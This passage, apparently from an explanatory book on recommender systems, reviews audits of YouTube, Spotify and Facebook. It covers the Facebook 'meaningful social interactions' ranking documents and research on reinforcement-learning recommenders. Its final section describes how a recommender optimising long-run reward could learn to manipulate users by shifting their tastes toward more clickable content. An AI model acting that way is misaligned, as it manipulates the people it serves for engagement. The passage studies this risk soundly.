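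Conspiracy videos made up almost 10% of recommendations at their peak in late 2018 and about 3% at their low around June 2019. But when the team gave more weight to recommendations attached to popular videos, the share rebounded steadily after May. By the end of the study, this weighted share was only 40% lower than when YouTube announced the change.

YouTube's 70% could still be correct, because the study counted what the system offered to a visitor with no viewing history, while YouTube measured how long real people watched. But both measurements started just after a peak, so part of the decline might have happened anyway.

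Faddoul and colleagues also found that ten channels that had supplied over 20% of the conspiratorial recommendations before April 2019 later supplied less than 0.5%. Five others, including Fox News and the Science Channel, went from supplying under 0.5% to 25%. Most of the rising channels mixed conspiracy videos with legitimate ones. The classifier found few recommended videos on the three subjects YouTube had named and none about the new coronavirus, but QAnon and ancient aliens remained common. The researchers conclude that YouTube could detect conspiracy videos and that its choice of which ones to demote was a policy decision. They could not tell whether the rebound came from creators adapting, from YouTube automating work that people had done by hand, or from looser criteria.

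### A forgotten song becomes a band's biggest

Spotify produced a harmless example of a similar problem. In June 2018, Damon Krukowski, formerly of the band Galaxie 500, wrote on his blog that "Strange" had become the band's most played song on Spotify by a wide margin, although it had never been a single or especially popular and was not on any prominent playlist.

Glenn McDonald, a Spotify employee whose title was "data alchemist," read the post and investigated. Stereogum's *Why Is The Obscure B-Side "Harness Your Hopes" Pavement's Top Song* recounts what he found. Plays of "Strange" had jumped in January 2017, the month Spotify switched autoplay on by default for every listener. When someone's chosen music ends, autoplay continues with similar songs. "Strange" resembled a lot of other music, so autoplay chose it often. At most 17 months passed between the jump and its detection.

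Krukowski suggested that the system might favor that song because it is slightly faster and louder than the band's others, with a steadier beat and a more predictable structure. If he is right, autoplay picks the song by each band that sounds most like other bands' songs. Each automatic play also raises the song's play count, which makes the system's choice look like listeners' preference and moves the song up the list of popular tracks on the band's page, where newcomers tend to start.

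In 2020 Stereogum found a likely second case. Pavement had left "Harness Your Hopes" off a 1997 album and released it on a minor record two years later. Archived copies of the band's Spotify page show that the song first appeared among its popular tracks in 2017, at the top of the list. By 2020 it had 28 million plays, seven million more than the band's 1990s hit, "Cut Your Hair." It later became Pavement's first gold record, according to American Songwriter's *How Pavement's "Harness Your Hopes" Unexpectedly Became Their First Gold Record*.

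Spotify confirmed that McDonald's statements were accurate but did not let him give an interview, and Stereogum reported no correction to autoplay. McDonald wanted more data before drawing a general conclusion. The timing of the jump is strong circumstantial evidence that autoplay caused it, but a holdout group of listeners without autoplay would have shown whether it did.

Spotify's logs contained the date when plays of "Strange" jumped, and an employee found it after a musician told him which song to look up. A team watching total listening time would have seen only that autoplay worked, because plays of "Strange" were a tiny fraction of the total.

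### Job ads with neutral targeting

On Facebook, advertisers specify who is eligible to see an ad and what they will pay, and a recommender chooses which eligible people see it. Most earlier work had examined how advertisers could exclude groups on purpose. For *Discrimination through optimization* (2019), Muhammad Ali, Piotr Sapiezynski and colleagues bought ads to test how Facebook chose among eligible people.

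Facebook runs an auction each time it has space for an ad. It ranks the ads roughly by multiplying each bid by the predicted chance that the person will respond. Suppose an advertiser bids $1 per click on an ad for lumber jobs, and the system predicts that 2% of men and 1% of women will click. Showing the ad is then worth two cents for a man and one cent for a woman. If competing ads are worth 1.5 cents, the ad wins only the auctions for men, so no women see it, even though the system predicted that they would click half as often as men.

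Ali and colleagues ran Facebook ads for 11 kinds of jobs, with the same eligible audience and bidding for each. In the most extreme results, the audience was 90% male and 72% white for lumber jobs, 85% female for supermarket cashier jobs, and 75% Black for jobs at taxi companies. The racial makeup of the audience for housing ads also varied with the ads' content. Facebook did not report the race of an ad's audience, so the team used North Carolina voter records, which list voters' race. They uploaded lists of Black voters from some regions and white voters from others, then inferred the audience's race from the regions where the ads appeared.

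The team tested whether a skew like this arises because men click more on the first day and the system learns from them. They took pictures stereotypically associated with men or with women and made them 98% transparent, so that people saw a blank white square but software could still read the image. Ads with the invisible pictures skewed toward men or women almost as much as ads with the visible ones. Viewers could not have reacted to pictures they could not see, so Facebook's software must have classified the images and predicted who would be interested.

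An ad's budget also affected who saw it. With the same content and targeting, men made up over 55% of the audience at very low budgets and under 45% at high ones, probably because other advertisers bid more to reach women.

The job results alone do not show that Facebook's predictions were wrong, because men may be more interested in lumber work. In 2021 Basileal Imana and colleagues addressed this objection by comparing ads for jobs that required the same qualifications. They advertised for delivery drivers at Domino's, whose drivers are mostly men, and at Instacart, whose drivers are more often women. Women made up a larger share of the audience Facebook chose for the Instacart ad. Its predictions had apparently reproduced the gender makeup of each company's workforce.

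It is not publicly known when the skew began. Facebook responded in 2019 that it had been looking at its delivery system and was exploring further changes. That March, days before the study appeared, the US Department of Housing and Urban Development had charged the company with housing discrimination in ad delivery as well as targeting.

In June 2022 Facebook's parent company, Meta, settled the resulting Justice Department lawsuit without admitting wrongdoing. It paid $115,054, the maximum penalty under the law, and agreed to retire a tool that helped advertisers find people similar to their existing customers. It also agreed to build a system to reduce skew in housing ads, and that system has been in use since January 2023. While an ad runs, the system compares the people who have seen it with everyone eligible to see it, by sex and estimated race, and adjusts the ad's bids to narrow the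 difference. By the end of 2023, the difference had to be no more than 10% for 91.7% of housing ads by sex and for 81% by estimated race. An outside reviewer checked compliance.

The settlement provided the kind of written constraint that Liu and Dean found missing from recommender systems. It came from a court case based on a law that already prohibited the outcome, and no comparable law covered conspiracy videos.

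### Does YouTube lead people to extremes?

The cases on YouTube contributed to a larger dispute about whether its recommendations turn moderate viewers into extremists, an idea often called the rabbit hole. YouTube denies that this happens. Kaiser said in an interview excerpted in the Berkman Klein Center's *How YouTube was recommending kids' videos to pedophiles* (2019) that "the algorithm doesn't force you to click on anything" but makes it easier to go further. Measuring the effect therefore requires measuring both what YouTube recommends and what viewers do with those recommendations, which few studies have done.

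Manoel Horta Ribeiro and colleagues published some of the first large-scale evidence of users moving toward more extreme channels in *Auditing Radicalization Pathways on YouTube* (2020). They analyzed 72 million comments on videos from 349 channels, which they sorted into mainstream media, two milder groups of contrarian and right-wing channels, and the openly white nationalist alt-right. Many people who commented on alt-right videos had earlier commented only on the milder groups, though this doesn't show that recommendations caused the shift. When the team followed recommendations without a viewing history, they could reach alt-right channels only through YouTube's channel suggestions, not its video suggestions.

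In *Examining the Consumption of Radical Content on YouTube* (2021), Homa Hosseinmardi and colleagues used the web browsing records of 309,813 Americans from 2016 to 2019 to study what people watched. Far-right videos had a small, devoted audience whose share stayed fairly stable, and many of its members arrived from other websites. Viewers did not drift toward the far right as a session went on. Such a drift would be expected if each recommendation were slightly more extreme than the last. The period includes the years before YouTube's 2019 change, so that change alone cannot explain the result. The records cover what people opened but do not include the recommendations YouTube showed them.

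In 2020, Annie Chen and colleagues used a browser extension to record what 1,181 people watched on YouTube and what the site recommended to them. Their paper, *Subscriptions and External Links Help Drive Resentful Users to Alternative and Extremist YouTube Channels* (2023), found that 6% of participants watched at least one video from an extremist channel, and that 0.6% of participants accounted for 80% of the time spent on such videos. These viewers had often scored high on racial or gender resentment in earlier surveys. Most subscribed to the channels or followed links from outside YouTube, and YouTube rarely recommended the videos to anyone else. The study could not determine how the subscribers first found the channels. Some may have followed a recommendation years earlier, when YouTube ranked videos differently.

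Audits with artificial accounts, known as sock-puppet audits, produced more alarming results. Muhammad Haroon and colleagues trained 100,000 accounts on videos with a particular political slant and found that YouTube then recommended more videos with that slant, especially to accounts on the far right. The further the accounts followed the recommendations, the more videos from problematic channels they were shown.

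*The Amplification Paradox in Recommender Systems* (Ribeiro, Veselovsky and West, 2023) explains how a system can favor extreme videos in audits even though its recommendations don't account for most of the viewing of those videos. According to the paper, an audit's artificial account clicks on whatever it is programmed to click, while most people find extreme videos unappealing and ignore them.

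Suppose one of every ten suggestions is extreme. An artificial account that picks suggestions at random has a 65% chance of watching at least one extreme video in ten picks, while a person who chooses the extreme suggestion only once in 200 times has about a 5% chance. The system also learns from these choices, offering more extreme videos in response to the artificial account's picks and fewer in response to the person's. In the paper's simulations, a system that would lead a blind follower to niche content could reduce how much of it people with ordinary tastes saw.

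This makes sock-puppet audits poor evidence about typical users, a point Stray, Thorburn and Bengani (2023) also make in *From "Filter Bubbles", "Echo Chambers", and "Rabbit Holes" to "Feedback Loops"*. The audits still show what the system will offer someone who keeps accepting its recommendations. In the home-video case, some people did keep accepting them, and an automated crawl found what YouTube was offering those people. A panel of ordinary viewers would probably include too few such people to reveal the pattern.

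An intermediate approach has real people follow recommendations by a fixed rule on their own accounts, so the results reflect their histories but not their choices about what to click. Brookings' *Echo chambers, rabbit holes, and ideological bias* describes a study of this kind, which found that recommendations pulled users slightly to the right on average. The recommendations also mildly narrowed the ideological range of what most people were shown, and led very few people to extreme content.

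Hosseinmardi and colleagues combined the two methods in *Causally Estimating the Effect of YouTube's Recommender System Using Counterfactual Bots* (2024). They gave four artificial accounts the viewing history of a real person. One account then continued with the videos that the person had watched next. The other three followed YouTube's suggestions by simple rules, such as always taking the next video in the queue. The difference between the first account and the other three is an estimate of how much of the person's later viewing came from their own choices.

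On average, the accounts that followed the recommendations watched less partisan content than the real people had, and the gap was widest for the heaviest partisan viewers. When an account with a partisan history switched to moderate videos, the sidebar stopped recommending partisan ones after about 30 videos, while the homepage changed more slowly. The histories dated from 2021 and 2022, after YouTube's 2019 changes, so the results don't show how the earlier system behaved, and outsiders can no longer test it.

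None of these studies measured whether the recommendations changed anyone's opinions. A 2025 study by Naijia Liu, Xinlan Emily Hu and colleagues measured this with nearly 9,000 participants. The researchers built a YouTube-like site with real videos and altered YouTube's actual recommendations so that some people received balanced suggestions and others received slanted or increasingly extreme ones. The suggestions influenced what people watched but had little effect on their policy views. Liu and colleagues argue that the burden of proof now lies with those who say the algorithm polarizes people. But participants used the site only briefly, so the experiments could not detect an effect that builds up over months, or a large one confined to a few people.

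## Facebook's change to "meaningful social interactions", 2018 to 2021

Researchers outside YouTube had to infer how it behaved from the recommendations they could collect. The evidence about Facebook is much richer because Frances Haugen, a former product manager there, disclosed more than 1,300 internal documents in 2021. According to CNN's *Internal Facebook documents revealed*, she made disclosures to the US Securities and Exchange Commission, her lawyers gave Congress redacted copies, and 17 American news organizations reviewed them. Many of the documents concern a change Facebook made in January 2018 to News Feed, its main stream of posts, and then spent years partly undoing. They record when employees noticed a problem and why managers rejected a remedy, which no outside audit could have revealed.

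### A new metric in just over a month

Through 2017, people on Facebook commented, liked and reshared less, and the number of posts they wrote themselves kept falling, as it had for years. *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place*, a 2021 Wall Street Journal article by Hagey and Horwitz, describes a fear inside the company that users might eventually leave altogether. Employees studied the decline but, as one data scientist wrote in 2020, "never really figured out why metrics declined," though they concluded that video and other professionally made content was probably part of the problem.

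Facebook publicly explained the change as a way to improve users' well-being. Mosseri (2018), the head of News Feed, wrote in *Bringing People Closer Together* that ranking would also favor posts that start conversations between people. Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive, cited research that passively watching videos was worse for people than interacting with friends, and said he expected people to spend less time on the site. Concern for well-being is compatible with wanting to keep users. An employee said in an internal training video that people would probably leave the app if it was bad for them.

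Facebook called its new metric "meaningful social interactions", or MSI. The News Feed team adopted it as a goal in November 2017 and needed weights for it by the end of the year. *Likes, anger emojis and RSVPs*, Metz's account of the formula for CNN, quotes an internal note of December 21, 2017, in which employees asked how they could use rigorous research to decide "in a little over one month" how much a like or a comment should count.

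Facebook surveyed more than 69,000 people in five countries about which kinds of feedback they found meaningful. It also used experiments that gave some posts a few more likes or comments to predict how many more posts people would write after receiving each kind of feedback. The weights therefore reflected both what users found meaningful and what kept them posting, which was the company's problem. For example, many respondents placed little value on having their posts reshared, yet a reshare with a substantial comment attached received the highest weight. Jenna Burrell of the research institute Data & Society noted that the surveys apparently did not ask about the content of posts or comments.

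### How the points added up

In the first half of 2018, a like was worth 1 point. A reaction emoji such as "love" or "angry", or a reshare without added text, was worth 5. CBS News' *Liberals to "Moscow Mitch," conservatives to QAnon* lists an ordinary comment at 15 points. A substantial comment, one with roughly five or more different words, was worth 30.

Under these weights, a post with 100 likes scores 100. A post with 20 likes, 10 angry reactions and 5 long, argumentative comments scores 20 × 1 + 10 × 5 + 5 × 30 = 220. The second post scores higher with only 35 interactions, and its score would be the same if the reactions and comments were friendly.

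Facebook then multiplied the points by a number based on how close the two people interacting were, such as 0.5 for members of the same group and 0.3 for strangers. If everyone who responded to the second post were a stranger to its author, its score would fall from 220 to 66. This gave some protection against arguments between strangers, but reshares could weaken it. When someone reshared a party's attack on its opponents, many of the people who argued underneath were her friends, so their comments presumably counted for more.

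These points measure past interactions, but the system has to predict future ones to rank a feed. One of its predictions, which Facebook called "downstream MSI", raised a post's position if people were likely to comment on it or share it as it passed from one reshare to the next.

As a simplified example, suppose the system predicts a 40% chance that a user will like a friend's vacation photo and a 4% chance that she will write a substantial comment on it. Leaving closeness aside, the photo scores 0.4 × 1 + 0.04 × 30 = 1.6. For a political post, the system predicts a 10% chance of an angry reaction, a 1% chance of a substantial comment and a 5% chance that she will reshare it without text. That post scores 0.1 × 5 + 0.01 × 30 + 0.05 × 5 = 1.05, so the photo ranks first. But if the system also predicts that her friends will write two substantial comments whenever she reshares the political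 post, that adds 0.05 × 60 = 3 points. The political post then ranks first with 4.05, although she will probably not interact with it.

### Good figures and early warnings

Before the launch, Facebook ran three tests of the new scale, at various strengths, on some of its users. The change succeeded by the company's usual measures. In tests from August 2018, it had slowed the fall in comments and mostly increased the number of people who used Facebook each day. Hagey and Horwitz report that time on the platform fell, as Zuckerberg had predicted. But Metz quotes an internal note from November 2019 that listed time spent looking at News Feed among the measures that had risen. The two accounts may differ because the measure in the note covered only the feed.

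The benefits varied by country and did not last. In April 2018 Facebook found that the metric was reducing the number of daily users on Android phones in India. By the end of September the company was combining MSI with more video in 11 countries. In early 2019 the ranking team concluded that optimizing for MSI no longer made people open the app more often.

In the summer of 2018, Facebook's data scientists surveyed users repeatedly and found that many thought their feeds had become worse. These surveys were an early sign of trouble at a time when most engagement figures looked healthy.

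Some warnings had been more specific. *Five points for anger, one for a 'like'* (Merrill and Oremus, 2021), a Washington Post investigation, reports that Facebook began counting an emoji reaction as five likes in 2017. An employee soon wrote that favoring controversial posts could let in more spam, abuse and clickbait, and a colleague answered, "It's possible." Outside the company, the newsletter editor Frederic Filloux wrote in 2018 that giving groups more weight "could backfire terribly" by enclosing people in bubbles, according to The Markup.

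In the fall of 2018, Jonah Peretti, chief executive of the online publisher BuzzFeed, emailed a senior Facebook official to say that the most divisive material was going viral. His example was the BuzzFeed post "21 Things That Almost All White People are Guilty of Saying", which drew 13,000 shares and 16,000 comments, many from people attacking BuzzFeed or arguing about race. Even at 15 points each, and after applying the multiplier for strangers, those comments would count the same as 72,000 likes. Peretti wrote that his staff felt pressure to make bad content, while posts about animals or self-care had trouble finding an audience.

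Peretti had an interest in the matter, since BuzzFeed's traffic had fallen by 13% in the first half of the year. But Facebook's own data supported part of his complaint. A researcher found in November 2018 that links to BuzzFeed got more clicks when the comments under them were more negative, and that the same was true for 13 other popular publishers and domains. The researcher concluded in a memo that the financial incentives Facebook created for publishers did "not appear to be aligned with our mission".

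### Publishers and parties become part of the loop

On April 1, 2019, two Facebook researchers reported complaints that political parties in Europe had made to the company. One Polish party's social media team estimated that its posts had gone from half negative to 80% negative because of the new ranking. Spanish parties said that harsh attacks on opponents drew the most engagement and that they felt trapped in negative campaigning. Some parties said they had changed their policy positions to do better on Facebook. The researchers had heard similar complaints from Taiwan and India.

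This feedback loop includes the people who write the posts. For example, a political party publishes an attack and a policy proposal. The attack draws more comments, so the system shows it to more people. The party's staff see the difference in their figures and write more attacks. Users react to a feed with more attacks in it, and the next version of the model is trained on those reactions. The loop would continue even if the model predicted every comment correctly.

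Ordinary users also sent signals they did not intend. CBS News cites an internal report that people who commented to object to a post did not know that this would lead the system to show them similar posts. Zuckerberg had once suggested in a public reply that people use the angry reaction to show dislike, but that reaction had the same effect.

The tests before the launch could hardly have shown how political parties would respond. A party does not rewrite its campaign because a small share of users has a different ranking. Once it adapts after a full launch, its new posts reach everyone, including any users who still have the old ranking, so an A/B test misses most of the effect. Facebook learned how the parties had responded by talking to them.

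The parties' accounts are still weak evidence of how large the effect was. The parties were estimating their own behavior, and blaming an algorithm is more comfortable than admitting to their own choices. Hagey and Horwitz cite an analysis by the security company Constella Intelligence, in which insults and threats on Spanish political pages rose by 43% over 15 months. But that period began with the clashes over Catalan independence in the fall of 2017, which would have made people angrier however Facebook ranked posts.

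Some later research supports the idea that the change helped political content. Engadget's *Facebook's algorithm change in 2018 benefitted Republican groups, researchers say* describes a 2022 study of local American parties. By the first half of 2019, shares of local Republican parties' posts had doubled relative to those of Democratic parties, though Democrats posted more often. The rise did not occur on Twitter, which suggests a cause specific to Facebook, but the researchers said they could not be sure of the cause. *Demographic Divides in Political Content Exposure on Facebook* (2026) compares three large changes to the feed and finds that this one altered the mix of posts most. The change reduced posts from pages, but political content probably survived because it provokes the conversations that the new ranking rewarded.

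*Analyzing News Engagement on Facebook* (2024) suggests a reason why rewarding comments might favor extreme material even if most people dislike it. Users with more extreme views comment more and read more extreme sources, so extra weight on comments gives their tastes more influence over what others see.

It is doubtful, however, that negativity generally increases engagement on Facebook. *Negative news posts are less prevalent and generate lower user engagement* (2025) examined news posts in six countries and found that negative ones, especially about politics, drew fewer reactions and comments than others and no more shares. This may not hold for political parties, whose audiences may differ from those of news outlets. Nor does it cover negative comments, which the researcher who checked Peretti's complaint measured and which can appear under a cheerful post. But the finding makes it unlikely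 that the 2018 formula favored every kind of bad news.

### Reshares

Facebook's data scientists found that misinformation, toxicity and violent content were unusually common among reshares. In April 2019 one of them proposed limiting "deep reshares", which reach people who neither follow nor know the original author. Others later focused on downstream MSI. Tests showed that reducing its influence on posts about health and civic matters, such as politics, reduced the spread of false content. Facebook made that change in the spring of 2020.

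Anna Stepanov, who led a team working on these problems, asked Zuckerberg to extend the change to other subjects. According to her April 2020 memo, he was open to a test but did not think the company could "go broad" and would not launch the change "if there was a material tradeoff with MSI impact." Employees were proposing to correct a flaw in MSI, but any lost MSI would count against the proposal, including lost comments from arguments that the change prevented.

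Because the fix covered only two subjects, it also depended on software that could recognize them. Facebook's *Big Levers Ranking Experiment*, an undated internal document, says that the classifier for civic content missed a lot of it in many countries at risk of violence. Facebook employees therefore planned a month-long test in most of the highest-risk countries outside the United States. One version would remove the prediction of downstream sharing for all posts. The others would slow posts that were spreading quickly between users or downrank posts that had already passed through two or more reshares. These rules work in any language because they do not depend on identifying what a post is about.

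### The angry reaction

The dispute over the angry emoji lasted more than a year. During 2018, Facebook cut the weight of all reactions from five likes to four. In 2019 its data scientists confirmed that angry reactions were much more frequent on misinformation, toxic posts and low-quality news. That April the company began to downrank posts with a disproportionate number of angry reactions, and in July employees proposed cutting the weight of several reactions to one like or to zero.

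Late that year, managers rejected a worldwide change at the last minute. An employee later wrote that "the voice of caution" had won, because the company did not want to distinguish between emotions. Some staff reasonably objected that anger is an ordinary human emotion and that posts that provoke it may be essential to a protest against a corrupt government. However, counting an angry reaction as four or five likes was not neutral either, since it rewarded posts for provoking anger.

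In early 2020, Facebook cut the weight of every reaction to 1.5 times that of a like. That September, it cut the weight of the angry reaction to zero and raised "love" and "sad" to two. According to a planning document that Metz quotes, employees had asked the communications department whether a weight of zero or 0.5 for the angry reaction would be easier to defend in public.

Afterward, company data scientists found that users saw less misinformation, disturbing content and graphic violence, while their activity on Facebook did not change. Merrill and Oremus conclude that the feared tradeoff did not exist. They are probably right about the last step, but that step was small. An internal count from 2020 recorded 429 million angry reactions and 63 billion likes a week. At 1.5 points each, the angry reactions added up to about 1% of the points from likes, though they made up a much larger share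 of the score of a post that angered people. Facebook also stopped counting single-character comments around the same time, so the change in the emoji's weight may not explain all of the improvement.

Other parts of the scoring made such repairs less effective. In 2019 a data scientist discovered that scores had no upper limit. The average post scored a few hundred, but a few reached a billion. Facebook might halve the score of a post it judged harmful. This pushed an ordinary post far down the feed, but a post with a billion points still had 500 million and stayed at the top. "Scary thought: civic demotions not working," an employee wrote. Downranking failed again in 2021 and 2022, when a fault in the ranking went uncorrected for months.

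Employees also had trouble finding out why a post ranked where it did. In *Here's What the Facebook Papers Say About the Ranking Algorithms*, Cameron, Wodinsky and DeGeurin list a document in which an employee regrets the loss of an internal tool called "Understand This Post's Ranking". They also report that staff regarded the system as too complex to understand.

### Groups and the test account "Carol"

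By 2016, Facebook had evidence of a different problem in its recommendations. *Facebook Executives Shut Down Efforts to Make the Site Less Divisive* (Horwitz and Seetharaman, 2020) describes a presentation that year by Monica Lee, a sociologist at the company. She found extremist content thriving in more than a third of large German political groups, most of them private or secret. According to the presentation, "64% of all extremist group joins are due to our recommendation tools", mainly "Groups You Should Join" and "Discover".

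That figure counts people who joined through a recommendation, some of whom would have found the group anyway. It is also hard to interpret without the same figure for ordinary groups, such as gardening clubs, which might be just as high. Still, it describes what real users did, whereas most outside studies could observe only what a platform offered.

*'Carol's Journey'*, an NBC News article (Zadrozny, 2021), reports that in the summer of 2019 a Facebook researcher also tested the site's recommendations by creating an account for Carol Smith, a fictional conservative mother in North Carolina who followed Fox News and Donald Trump but had shown no interest in conspiracy theories. Page recommendations became polarizing within one day, according to the study as quoted in Vice's *Facebook Knew It Was Fueling QAnon*. After two days, Facebook suggested groups devoted to QAnon, a conspiracy theory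 about a secret ring of pedophiles. Carol did not join them, but within a week her feed was full of groups and pages that had broken Facebook's rules.

Two similar accounts suggested that the problem extended beyond American conservatives. An account for a liberal American soon received hostile memes about the Republican senator Mitch McConnell. Another, in India, received so much violent material about border clashes with Pakistan that the researcher reported seeing more images of dead people in three weeks than in her whole life before.

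The test used only three accounts and, like other sock-puppet audits, cannot show what typical users experienced. But QAnon did grow, and by the summer of 2020 an internal investigation had found thousands of private QAnon groups and pages with millions of members and followers. Facebook banned the movement that year. A departing researcher wrote that the company had known for over a year how quickly its recommendations could lead people to such groups. Investigators blamed part of the delay on having looked at each group separately instead of at the movement as a whole.

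Facebook told CBS News that the Carol project was a "perfect example" of research that improves its systems and that the project had contributed to the decision to remove QAnon. After the attack on the US Capitol in January 2021, the company canceled plans to resume recommending civic and health groups, according to a Wall Street Journal article excerpted on Election Law Blog.

### Why managers refused some proposals

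Many proposals for reducing division failed as much for political reasons as for commercial ones. In 2017 Carlos Gomez Uribe, who had run Netflix's recommender before joining Facebook, wanted to limit the influence of extremely active users. Such users have a disproportionate effect on what a system learns, as Chaslot described at YouTube, and Facebook's most active accounts were far more partisan than average. His proposal, "Sparing Sharing", would have reduced the spread of posts that these accounts favored more than other users did.

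Joel Kaplan, Facebook's policy chief, worried about how the change would affect publishers with enthusiastic followings. People familiar with the discussion told Horwitz and Seetharaman that he gave the example of Girl Scouts promoting cookies. Zuckerberg approved the change but cut its strength by 80%. Negative reviews from the policy team also ended work on a system to classify extremely partisan content. Facebook had more American accounts and publishers on the far right than on the far left, so even a politically neutral measure against clickbait affected conservatives more.

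Kaplan said he was trying to bring discipline to the process and had approved some changes. In *Facebook Killed News Feed Fixes Over Fear of Conservative Backlash*, Cameron, Wodinsky and DeGeurin quote Facebook denying that it had withheld feed changes because of their effect on one party, but argue that the documents contradict this denial. An internal Facebook memo at least confirms that policy staff usually reviewed significant ranking changes.

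### Facebook's reply and what it knew

A Facebook spokeswoman told CNN that MSI was not a "sea change", because the company had already used likes, comments and shares in ranking, and that "significant" internal and external research had led to it. Both statements are partly true. Mosseri's announcement said that the old ranking used these signals, but Zuckerberg had called MSI a major change at the time. The surveys and tests did take place, though the research that set the weights had to be done in a few weeks.

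Another spokesman, Andy Stone, said that a ranking change was not the source of the world's divisions, since some had been growing for decades. The accusation in the internal reports was narrower: that the ranking rewarded divisive posts, and that publishers and political parties had responded to this incentive. According to Fox Business' *Facebook defends 2018 algorithm changes, blames 'partisan divisions' on history*, the company also said that interacting with friends and family was better for people's well-being than the alternative. That may be true of the interactions Facebook had in mind, but the formula gave arguments the same points as those interactions.

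Clegg (2021), then Facebook's vice president of global affairs, replied in *What the Wall Street Journal Got Wrong* that the newspaper had selected quotations to suggest that the company systematically ignored its own research. He argued that the drawbacks of some proposed fixes outweigh their benefits. The documents do contain several changes that followed from research, so "systematically ignored" would be too strong. They also show that the company sometimes expected a change to have a drawback that turned out to be negligible, as with the angry reaction.

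When Facebook launched MSI, it expected publishers to lose traffic, and at least one employee had foreseen a risk of clickbait. No one is reported to have warned that political parties would change what they posted. James Barnes, who left Facebook in 2019, said the platform had become so complex that the company did not understand how the change might backfire.

That excuse no longer applied by April 2019, because employees had linked negative comments to clicks, heard from political parties, and identified reshares as a main route for harmful content. From then on, Facebook knew about the problem and left it partly in place. The company had known within about six months of the launch that many users thought their feeds had become worse, but it took roughly another two years to reduce the angry reaction's weight in ranking to zero.

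Facebook's *Incorporating More Feedback Into News Feed Ranking* (April 2021) said that surveys give a more complete picture of what people value than engagement does. In August 2021, the company said it was expanding tests that gave less weight to predicted comments and shares when ranking political content. Lars Backstrom, the vice president of engineering responsible for the ranking, said the drawbacks of relying on engagement for sensitive subjects outweighed the benefits.

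The new policy also had a large side effect. *Changes to the Facebook Algorithm Decreased News Visibility Between 2021-2024* (2025) analyzed 5.2 million posts from 40 American news organizations and found a steep fall in reactions that coincided with the restrictions on political content, although the outlets had not reduced their output. The company, now called Meta, ended the policy in January 2025.

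## Can a recommender learn to change its users? Theory and tests since 2019

Political parties changed what they posted to suit Facebook's ranking. The computer scientist Stuart Russell went further in his 2019 book *Human Compatible*, arguing that an algorithm that maximizes clicks learns to make ordinary users more predictable, because predictable people are easier to get clicks from. *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems* (Kasirzadeh and Evans, 2021) narrows Russell's concern to recommenders that learn from long-run reward, which may choose items for their lasting influence on a user as well as to suit her present interests.

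A recommender can learn to change its users only if its recommendations affect what they want, and if some of the tastes they could acquire would produce more engagement than their current ones. *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan, Russell and colleagues, 2022) suggests two reasons why they might. The platform may have more content for some tastes than for others, and a strong taste for one kind of content may produce more engagement than a mild one. Training must also credit a recommendation with clicks that come much later, and the system needs enough data to discover the connection. If either of these last two conditions fails, a recommender may still change its users, but not because training rewarded the change.

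### Next clicks and long-run reward

A recommender trained to predict the next click or the next few minutes of watching learns by comparing each prediction with what the user does almost immediately afterward. If a video changes the user's taste a month later, that change doesn't affect the training score for showing it.

Reinforcement learning can take later effects into account. Engineers describe the user's recent history as a state, each recommendation as an action, and clicks or watch time as a reward. The system learns a policy, which is a rule for choosing an action in each state, that makes the following sum as large as possible on average:

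return = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

Here r₁ is the reward from the current recommendation, r₂ the reward from the next one, and so on. The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1 and sets the weight given to later rewards. If γ is 0, only the current reward matters. If γ is 0.9, a click ten steps from now counts about 35% as much as a click now.

YouTube was using such a method by the time Russell's book appeared. *Top-K Off-Policy Correction for a REINFORCE Recommender System* (Chen, Beutel and colleagues, 2018) described a YouTube production system that chose among millions of videos with REINFORCE, a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm. REINFORCE makes a choice more likely in proportion to the total reward that followed it.

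The system learned from logs from earlier versions of the recommender, so Chen and colleagues had to correct for what those versions tended to show. They used the same kind of probability ratio as Bing's engineers had in 2012. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) explains one of their simulations, in which ten items have rewards from 1 to 10. The old system shows the worst item in 10 of every 55 cases and the best in only one. Without the correction, the new system shows each item in proportion to its reward multiplied by its past frequency, so it shows the middling items most often and the best one no more often than the worst. With the correction, it finds the best item.

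In a second Google project, Ie, Jain and colleagues extended the approach to whole lists of videos (*Reinforcement Learning for Slate-based Recommender Systems*, 2019). They noted that most practical recommenders still estimated only immediate engagement.

These publications show that YouTube had a method that could reward a recommendation for its later effects, but not that the method covered a long enough period to reward a change in taste. The method in *Session-Level Optimization for Large-Scale Retrieval using REINFORCE with Multi-Step Off-Policy Correction* (2026) adds up rewards over a single session, which is probably too short for most tastes to change much.

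Looking further ahead is difficult with logged data because the full correction multiplies the probability ratios of all the steps. If a new policy is twice as likely as the old one to make each of ten choices, that sequence gets a weight of 2¹⁰ = 1,024. A few unusual sequences can dominate the estimate, which limits what a recommender can learn about its slow effects on users, good or bad.

Companies still have a commercial reason to try. *Learned Ranking Function* (2024) describes a system in use on YouTube that directly optimizes long-term user satisfaction. Satisfaction is a better proxy than clicks, but a system could raise it by changing what people like instead of finding what they already like.

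### A user whose taste moves

An example shows how the two kinds of training can lead to opposite choices. Suppose a user divides her interest between cooking and politics, and the share for politics, x, starts at 0.2. She clicks on a cooking video with probability 0.4 × (1 − x) and on a political video with probability 0.8 × x. Someone interested only in politics therefore clicks on political videos twice as often as someone interested only in cooking clicks on cooking videos.

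Each week the system shows her 100 videos on one subject, and her taste moves a fifth of the way toward that subject. A week of politics raises x from 0.2 to 0.36, while a week of cooking lowers it to 0.16.

| Week | Clicks if the system shows only cooking | Clicks if it shows only politics |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 32 | 16 |
| 2 | 34 | 29 |
| 3 | 35 | 39 |
| 5 | 37 | 54 |
| 10 | 39 | 71 |
| All ten weeks | 364 | 514 |

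A system that maximizes this week's clicks shows cooking every week to a user who starts out preferring it, because each week of cooking makes her like it more. Over ten weeks, however, politics produces 41% more clicks than cooking, so a system that counted all ten weeks equally could learn to show her politics instead. Cooking still earns more discounted clicks if each week counts half as much as the one before (γ = 0.5), but politics earns more if each week counts 90% as much (γ = 0.9).

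Both policies change her interests. After ten weeks, politics makes up about 2% of them under the first policy and 91% under the second. A researcher who saw only that her interests had narrowed could not tell which kind of training had caused it.

The result also depends on the assumptions about her. If her taste moved only 2% of the way each week, politics would bring 215 clicks over the ten weeks and cooking 327. If devoted political viewers clicked no more often than devoted cooking viewers, politics would bring 257 clicks and cooking 364, even at the faster rate.

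### Drift without a reward for it

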